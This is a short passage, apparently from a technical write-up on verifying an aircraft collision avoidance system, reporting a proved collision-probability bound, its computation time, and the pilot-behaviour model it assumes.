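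For the full problem, the program proved that the collision probability is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds ahead. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound depends on a model of the aircraft's motion that assumes the pilot accelerates against an advisory 20% of the time.
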